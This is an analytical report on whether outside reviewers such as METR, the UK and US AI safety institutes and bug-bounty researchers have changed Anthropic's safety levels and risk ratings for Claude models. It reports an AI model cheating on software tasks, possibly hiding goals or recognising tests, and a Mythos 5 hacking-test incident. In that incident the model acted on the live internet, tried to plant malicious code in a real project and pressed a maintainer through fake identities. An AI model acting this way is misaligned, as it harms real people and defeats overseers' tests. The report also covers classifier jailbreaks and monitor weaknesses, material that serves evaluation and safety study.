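METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. It wanted to check the answers by privately interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had gone into its models.

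A question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Developers can look for bad intentions in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this works less well if training has penalised the model for revealing such intentions. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure on Opus 4's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

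Anthropic made other changes as well. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so the number of original issues no longer listed was greater than the drop in the totals. METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had withheld about the differences between its models, and Anthropic added some of this information.

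The three significant issues that remained were:

1. Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without first reasoning about it in writing, either by habit or because training had taught it to.
2. The model might recognise a test without showing that it had done so, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable than the company claimed.
3. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

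One minor issue for METR was that very expensive scaffolding might let Opus 4 reliably complete software tasks lasting an hour. Another was its doubt that Anthropic's practice audits showed much. Auditors had found problems that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but those problems were broad and easy to trigger, while the main concern was rare or subtle misbehaviour.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Its disagreements slightly reduced its confidence, but it considered Opus 4 too limited to pose a significant risk. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic checked the review before publication but asked for no changes.

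No determination depended on the report or on METR's verdict. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below AI R&D-4, so its policy did not require a written case about misaligned goals. Anthropic described the report as "not currently load-bearing". If METR had found a critical flaw, Anthropic would have had reason to re-examine its safeguards, but not necessarily the model's level.

Anthropic referred to the pilot again in its reasoning about Opus 4.5. It wrote that the report would have satisfied the AI R&D-4 requirement for Opus 4, and that it strongly believed it could make at least as strong a case for Opus 4.5. METR's agreement covered Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and other models within the report's stated limits, but not Opus 4.5. Anthropic had already placed Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 outside those limits.

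## Can outside reviewers correct Anthropic's risk judgements since the 2026 policy?

In the first half of 2026, METR twice corrected the evidence behind Anthropic's risk judgements, but the judgements stayed the same. METR agreed with the judgements, partly because of evidence that appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. In August 2026, Anthropic changed two of its risk ratings and attributed the changes to incidents and to a gap in its own safeguards.

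### From levels to Risk Reports

Under version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer has to determine which ASL each new model needs. It promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For more capable future models, Anthropic considered fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make that its models are safe.

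The policy still has capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for automated research. Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer have a threshold. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and separately what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", because a company that paused to add protections while its competitors went ahead might leave the world less safe.

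This split reduces the effect an outside finding can have. Under version 2.2, if a specialist had shown that a model crossed CBRN-4, the model would have needed ASL-4 protections. Anthropic had never finished defining those protections, so the finding could have stopped a release. For the nearest equivalent in version 3.0, Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Version 3.0 includes security strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers only as a recommendation for the industry.

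Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of a Capability Report on each model. The Risk Report covers all of the company's released models and some internal ones, and estimates the risk that remains after protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

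Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, so a reviewer may be judging a model that people have used for months. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but its rules on external review cover only Risk Reports.

Anthropic has also loosened its duty to consult outsiders earlier in the process. Version 2.2 of its policy required it to seek outside experts' input while developing and running its tests. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it will "usually" seek feedback on a draft from trusted outsiders and include outside tests "as appropriate".

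### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic must complete an external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". Version 3.4 of the policy, the latest version, defines both terms. A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold requires either that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. A report is significantly redacted if outside researchers could not judge its conclusions from the public text. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition.

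A finding that a model has dangerous biological capabilities cannot trigger this rule. If a model crossed both weapons thresholds but not the research threshold, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted Risk Report on it without external review, unless the Trust intervened.

Since 29 April 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.2 of the policy, the Trust has been able to request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must carry it out. Previously, Anthropic had to consult the Trust about its choice of reviewers but did not need its approval. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly, which gives the Trust some basis for deciding when to request a review.

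| Question | Rule in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | Anthropic, after consulting the Board and with the Trust's approval |
| Who is eligible? | Experts in testing for dangerous abilities who have reasons to be candid, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff |
| What do they see? | Each section goes to at least one reviewer, with only legally necessary redactions |
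| When do they report? | Anthropic sends the report within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days |
| What may they publish? | Anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct |
| Must Anthropic act on the review? | No |

The policy does not require Anthropic to answer a reviewer, change a rating or delay a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive "any available external feedback" before they approve a Risk Report, but a reviewer with 30 days to comment may easily finish after they have decided. They must then pass the internal feedback to the Board and the Trust. Version 2.2 also required them to pass on external feedback, but version 3.4 does not mention it at this step. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report,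 and that it may later require this.

### METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6

METR did the first review of 2026 while the new policy was coming into force. It covered the sabotage report that Anthropic had promised for Opus 4.6 under the old policy. Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with this but disputed much of the argument for it.

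One of METR's objections was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial scenarios, and good behaviour in a scenario the model knows is a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR also reported that, on one of its own sets of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR was therefore "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

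METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had presented little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had also used to rule out AI R&D-4. METR did not think such a small survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability, and it believed Anthropic could still build tests that would.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of its answers settled the matter. METR had been concerned about whether training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power, but downgraded the issue from significant to minor after Anthropic shared the results of further automated scans and human checks. Opus 4.6 had also done much better than earlier models in a test of whether a model can secretly complete a suspicious side task. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that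 the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had based its argument on misaligned goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not made clear which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The revisions changed the substance of the argument but not Anthropic's conclusion or METR's overall verdict.

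METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The people who approved the release could not have had this evidence.

### The survey behind an ASL determination

METR's second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), bears more directly on a safety level. It examined a section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic again relied on the staff survey, this time to argue that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

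Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had initially given a different answer. Three thought Opus 4.6 was likely to become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

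METR then learned that one of the five had never directly given the negative answer. Anthropic had counted the person's response as negative anyway because the person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the summary inaccurate. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one had not directly answered.

The miscount matters little by itself, because five out of 16 is still fewer than half, and fewer than half was enough to pass this part of the Opus 4.5 survey.

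METR's criticism of the survey's design is more serious. The lowest probability that participants could choose was "<50%", so if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, the result would still have looked unanimous. Participants read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to rule ASL-4 in or out, and one table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people who had given alarming answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but following up this way can only reduce the number of alarming answers.

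METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because its own randomised trials had shown how hard this is. It also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. A model might do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. That would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

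METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field. METR wrote that without this outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues "critical", meaning serious enough for it to reject the main conclusion. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient.

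METR was judging the Risk Report, not the earlier ASL determination, but Anthropic had based both mainly on the same survey, so the published case for keeping Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4 was probably weak too. The determination may still have been right, since METR agreed that the model was not close to fully automating research. A different determination would have changed little, because Anthropic had already done what AI R&D-4 requires.

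METR expected Anthropic to clarify that a participant had not directly answered the question, and to add the word "modest" when describing the software improvements that the question had assumed. These corrections would resolve one significant issue and one minor issue, leaving four significant and three minor. The rating would stay at "very low".

METR began this review on 6 March and published it about nine weeks later, on 8 May (METR, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either review but did not, although METR reworded one minor issue in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. A general veto would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which gives formal reviewers the freedom to publish. METR described its reviews as part of a pilot and wants Anthropic to be able to remove only sensitive information in future.

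METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has published a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### What changed the ratings in August

Anthropic published a separate analysis of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and corrected its wording in a few places three days later. According to the changelog in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), one correction clarified that testers had attacked one key component of Anthropic's monitoring system, not the whole system. The changelog does not credit an outsider with any of the corrections.

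The next full Risk Report followed on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains why Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. The fault also switched off logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts for misuse, and it found no clearly concerning cases.

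A reviewer probably could not have caught this by reading the February report. Anthropic admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" when it wrote that report, so even the unredacted text would not have mentioned the problem. Reviewers can test an argument against the evidence they receive, but they would have to inspect the company's systems to find a gap that it had missed.

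Anthropic also raised its current rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was inclined to call the risk "medium". He also wrote that Anthropic found problems in its own tests, including three cases in which models hacked real websites, only after events at OpenAI led it to review its records. If so, the events at OpenAI affected this rating more than any reviewer did.

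The Trust had not requested a review of the August report. thezvi thought it should at least request one next time. A METR staff member did test the system that monitors how Anthropic's employees use its models, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that there were "none as severe as the ones we were already aware of", which is only mildly reassuring because the company already knew of worse ones.

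Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review a draft, which took 24 minutes. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an informative incident. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing further if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway. A Claude model does not meet the policy's conditions for an independent reviewer, but Mythos 5 did have access to internal messages and code, which the policy does not promise to outsiders.

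Two features of the August report match METR's earlier advice. METR had recommended building harder tests instead of relying on a staff survey. Anthropic then reported scores on CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Its best internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought that a full substitute for its researchers would score about 85%. METR had also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of its use towards 100%. By August, one automated monitor covered most employees' use of the most common programming tools without sampling, though only where the model reasoned at length. Anthropic may have made both changes for its own reasons, but if METR's reviews had a practical effect, these are the most likely examples.

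Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it also planned to work with METR on an independent review of two incidents involving models under evaluation.

### More access, fewer fixed consequences

Outside reviewers clearly have more influence than before in one respect, because METR's 2026 reviews are public and list each disagreement, so anyone can check which points Anthropic conceded. Anthropic did not publish the replies that METR and the government institutes gave to its Capability Reports. It says it wants reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own employees. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted Risk Report and can compare a reviewer's criticism with the full text.

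Access to redacted text may help reviewers less than answers to their questions. METR saw all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public sabotage report, and wrote that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions. It learned more by asking questions, which is how it found out about the miscounted survey answer. In the policy, Anthropic guarantees reviewers access to the text, but says only that it expects to "invest some time" in answering questions.

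Reviewers may have less influence under the current policy, mainly because their findings have fewer fixed consequences. Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so a verdict like METR's, that the published evidence was inadequate, would have been an argument for stronger protections even if the reviewer thought the model was probably safe. The current policy allows Anthropic to publish such a verdict and leave its rating unchanged. The ratings are also hard to challenge because, as thezvi observed, there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium".

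Anthropic can also change the remaining thresholds. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In version 3.3, Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and said the new wording better matched the danger it meant to address. According to The Next Web, the August report said that Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. A biologist's finding that a model gives significant help is therefore no longer enough to show that it crosses the threshold.

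Although the change loosened the threshold in some respects, it also extended it to weapons comparable in severity to COVID-19. The old threshold applied only to weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic's models might not have crossed the old threshold either. But thezvi worried that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace experts and ignores other ways it could help. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find another way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, a reviewer's best chance of changing a decision is to persuade Anthropic that the danger is real, whether or not a model has crossed the threshold.

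## Have government institutes' tests changed a safety level?

Government institutes have tested Claude models since 2024, but none of their published findings appears to have changed a model's safety level. The most detailed public results concern a 2024 model that was about as capable as others already on sale, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. The institutes' findings on later models' weapons abilities are mostly secret. In August 2026, Anthropic raised a risk rating ten days after UK AISI reported dangerous behaviour by a Claude model, but it had other reasons to do so, and that rating does not determine an ASL.

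### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The British and American institutes both tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff asked the model questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, had scientists review its work and tried to get past its refusals. They compared its abilities with those of the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

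| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. On the 40 public hacking challenges, the new model solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14, but the new model's score of 32.5% has a standard error of about 7 points. The new model's leads in reasoning and machine learning are larger, but US AISI and UK AISI had tuned their testing software to the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to avoid underestimating the new model. This tuning may have exaggerated the new model's lead over OpenAI's models.

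In biology, US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory-skills questions that Anthropic also used. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts on everything except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. That was the most worrying published result for the weapons threshold, although handling sequences is ordinary laboratory work and the questions were multiple choice. It also showed that testing a model without tools can understate what a well-equipped attacker could get from it. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings, so only one of the two institutes' results is public in the area that mattered most for the safety level.

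The institutes did not relate any result to Anthropic's capability thresholds. Comparing a model with its competitors helps show whether releasing it would add to the danger, but it cannot show that the model is below a fixed threshold. US AISI and UK AISI also told readers not to take the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic therefore had to decide for itself what the scores implied about the safety level.

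Anthropic received "initial findings" before the release, and the institutes published their report four weeks after the release, on 19 November. Anthropic determines the safety level before a release, so it may have already done so when the initial findings arrived. Neither the date it received them nor the date it determined the level is public.

Anthropic would almost certainly have chosen ASL-2 without the joint test, since most of the published scores were close to those of models already on the market. UK AISI's biology findings were probably not alarming, since four months later Anthropic drew on the institutes' analysis and kept the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2. Both institutes got past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, but this could not raise its level, because Anthropic already assumed attackers could do the same.

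### Tests with unpublished findings

Both institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. Anthropic named them in the system card but reported none of their findings. It wrote that they "will also receive" a minimally redacted copy of the Capability Report.

The future tense suggests the institutes did not yet have that copy when Anthropic wrote the sentence. The Capability Report had to be final before the determination, and Anthropic published the system card on launch day. Any comments the institutes made on the final report therefore probably came too late to affect the level. But they could have commented on an earlier draft, as Anthropic had invited them to do for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

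None of this shows when the institutes got their own test results. They did not need the Capability Report to test the model, and they may have sent Anthropic their findings weeks before the determination. They may also have been among the unnamed "red-teaming partners" whose impression of Opus 4 Anthropic cited when it activated ASL-3. If so, their work contributed to the decision, but the institutes' role cannot be traced because the partners are anonymous.

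The silence is not evidence that the results were reassuring. UK AISI had already withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and if an institute keeps such results private whatever they are, it will not publish alarming ones either.

The level Anthropic chose reveals a little about what the institutes found. Anthropic had already planned to release Opus 4 under ASL-3, so a finding that the model helped novices would not have changed the level. A finding that it substantially helped state weapons programmes could have raised the level to ASL-4. Since Anthropic ruled out ASL-4, the institutes either did not find this or did not convince the company.

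It is much more likely that they found nothing of the kind. A government that believed a company was about to release such a model could object in ways other than a test report. The American government used one in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted exports of two later Claude models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

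CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in 2025 Anthropic's own weapons tests covered only biological ones. For chemical weapons, it drew on the government institutes' analysis instead. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it had only high-level metrics and guidance from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Anthropic said that information about nuclear weapons is particularly sensitive, which makes the risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

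Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, says the company installed a then-leading version of Claude in a Top Secret environment so that the NNSA could test it. She says the agency has since red-teamed "successive Claude models" in its own secure cloud and sent Anthropic feedback. Her comments are quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a digest of a WIRED article.

To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold for all four kinds of weapon. For biological weapons, it could compare Deloitte's opinion with its own test scores, reread the transcripts or hire another firm. It had no such options for nuclear weapons. If the NNSA reported that a model had answered 30% of a set of secret questions correctly, Anthropic could not check whether the questions covered the hardest parts of building a weapon, repeat the test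 on a later snapshot or judge whether the test had become too easy. It would have to trust the agency's guidance or disregard it.

When Anthropic left a level unchanged, it may therefore have relied on outside testers most in the area where their work was hardest to check. Readers never see the agency's results, so they cannot tell whether a model passed comfortably or whether the results arrived before Anthropic made its determination. The secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the questions a model answered correctly could help someone build a weapon. But it also means a mistake by the agency could go unnoticed for years.

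The NNSA's results mattered most for models at ASL-2, which included every Claude model before May 2025 and, later, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4 and its successors already had ASL-3 protections, so a nuclear finding could have raised their level only if it was serious enough to require ASL-4.

Physical constraints also support the agency's reassurance, since a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a language model cannot supply. Many chemical weapons need less exotic materials, so Anthropic's lack of chemical tests was probably the more serious gap.

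Both arrangements had changed by September 2026. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, and had chemistry specialists red-team it. Two chemists judged its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it a score of 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. All the automated weapons tests in the system card were still about biology, so the evidence on chemical weapons came from a few people who disagreed widely, though readers can now see that disagreement.

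The RSP no longer has a nuclear or radiological threshold, so the NNSA's results cannot determine whether a model has crossed one. The agency may still be testing Claude models, but the Mythos 5.1 system card has no section on nuclear weapons.

### Mythos 5.1 and the missing British test

UK AISI has published more about Claude's hacking ability than about weapons. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as "a step up over previous frontier models", with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version did even better the following month, completing attacks on both of the institute's simulated networks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one network and 3 of 10 on the other, which no model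 had completed before. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who tried five times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

These results could not move a model across an RSP threshold, because version 3 has none for hacking. Anthropic rates hacking ability in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework describes a Tier 1 model as one that gives meaningful technical help but still needs people to carry out a large operation, and a Tier 2 model as one that can run a complete operation alone and develop new methods of attack.

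Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said the model was getting closer to Tier 2. Anthropic had seen it complete more tasks on its own, but had not seen it develop novel attacks. UK AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can complete a long attack alone, which is one part of the Tier 2 definition. The institute did not get to run them on Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September.

The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI but had given similar American organisations access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Kelly and Jones, 2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. That may be true of its major models, but Anthropic had also released Opus 4.1 without arranging new government tests.

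Neither Anthropic nor the British government has said much in public. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office telling the *Financial Times* that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The newspaper's unnamed sources described concern within the British government and the institute. Ticong reports no explanation from Anthropic, and notes that UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though that model had also been available only to selected American organisations.

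Two explanations seem plausible, but both are guesses. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another dispute with the American government after the June export restrictions. Or it may have become wary of outside hacking tests, since over the summer it had paused some of them and introduced requirements for partners that run unreleased models without hacking safeguards. But that wariness would not explain why UK AISI could not test the model's knowledge of biology, for example.

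Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1's risk and released it without UK AISI's results, concluding that the model was below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. It did have evidence from METR, which had access to the model for 10 business days and also relied on information from Anthropic. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

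The release is weaker evidence about earlier decisions, because government tests may have influenced those decisions even if Anthropic could have made them without the tests. Mythos 5.1 was also a modest advance on Mythos 5 in biology and AI research, so Anthropic could rely partly on what it knew about the earlier model. An independent test would have been most useful in hacking, where test scores rose more clearly. Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

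### What UK AISI found in Mythos 5

Five weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.1, UK AISI found that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a hacking test. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards, to measure the models' full abilities.

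The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the 17 actions came from 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. A maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

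UK AISI accepted part of the responsibility. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible within the permitted scope. The institute had also not told the model to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. But the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

Mythos 5 was available before this test, so the findings could have affected Anthropic's later view of the risk but not the model's original release.

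| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | The period covered by Anthropic's August Risk Report ends |
| 25–28 July | Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions during UK AISI's test |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents from its own hacking tests |
| 4 August | UK AISI publishes its findings |
| 14 August | Anthropic raises its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" |
| 1 and 22 September | Anthropic keeps the rating at "low" when it releases Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
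| 23 October | Anthropic and UK AISI publish fuller analyses |

In its first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". Ten days after UK AISI published its findings, Anthropic raised the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026). As The Next Web noted, the report covered only the period up to 15 July, so Anthropic went beyond that period to take later disclosures into account.

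UK AISI's report was probably one of these disclosures, but Anthropic did not single it out. The company's own incidents gave it at least as much reason for concern, because Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, whereas the most serious attempts UK AISI observed had failed. Anthropic would therefore probably have raised the rating without the institute's findings, which were at most a contributing factor.

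The higher rating did not change a safety level or prevent the release of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" when it released Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

UK AISI then repeated the test in simulation to investigate why Mythos 5 had behaved this way (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers found that the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation.

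Anthropic had already reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents. In July it had written that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking task that, much like UK AISI's faulty runs, has no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a simulated version, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

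According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped the newer models behave better, but UK AISI cannot rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test. If that is the explanation, the fall from 80% to 30% is poor evidence that Mythos 5.1 would behave better in real use. Anthropic also doubts how far the simulation predicts real behaviour.

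The October analyses gave Anthropic little reason to raise the rating again. XenoSpectrum reports that the company considered the British incident about as serious as one of its own, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic had disclosed the Mythos 5 incident before it set the rating at "low".

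## Have outside findings changed the safeguards instead of the level?

Outside testers have repeatedly found ways past the classifiers that protect Claude models, and Anthropic has repaired or rebuilt the classifiers in response. These are the clearest published cases of outside findings changing a model's safeguards, but none changed a model's level.

| Who found the weakness | When | What Anthropic changed | Did the level move? |
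|---|---|---|---|
| A bug bounty participant | By 22 May 2025 | Patched the flaw | No |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Before and after the launch of Opus 4 in May 2025 | Patched several flaws and restructured its safeguards | No |
| Amazon researchers | By 12 June 2026 | Added a new classifier to Fable 5 | No, and Anthropic no longer had to set one |

### The bounty before Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to decide whether its new classifiers met the required standard. To test them, Anthropic and the security company HackerOne ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), invited researchers attacked an unreleased version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on weapons topics. The programme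 ended on 18 May 2025, four days before Opus 4 launched.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Perrigo that the bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak, that the company had patched it and that the finder had received $25,000. That was the highest advertised reward, and Anthropic paid more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and drew out better answers, so it presumably took this one seriously. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic wrote more vaguely that the bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had effective remedies for all of them.

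Anthropic's reading of its own policy allowed it to find a vulnerability in its safeguards and still conclude that it met the standard. It took "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse to mean that it must put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon, and it rejected a reading that would require the safeguards to work every time. It also assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On this reading, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards only if attackers can find it fairly easily or keep using it for long enough.

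The bounty provided evidence on both points, and Anthropic listed it under four of the standard's seven criteria. But most of the published figures on how hard the classifiers are to beat come from a public challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the challenge used a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

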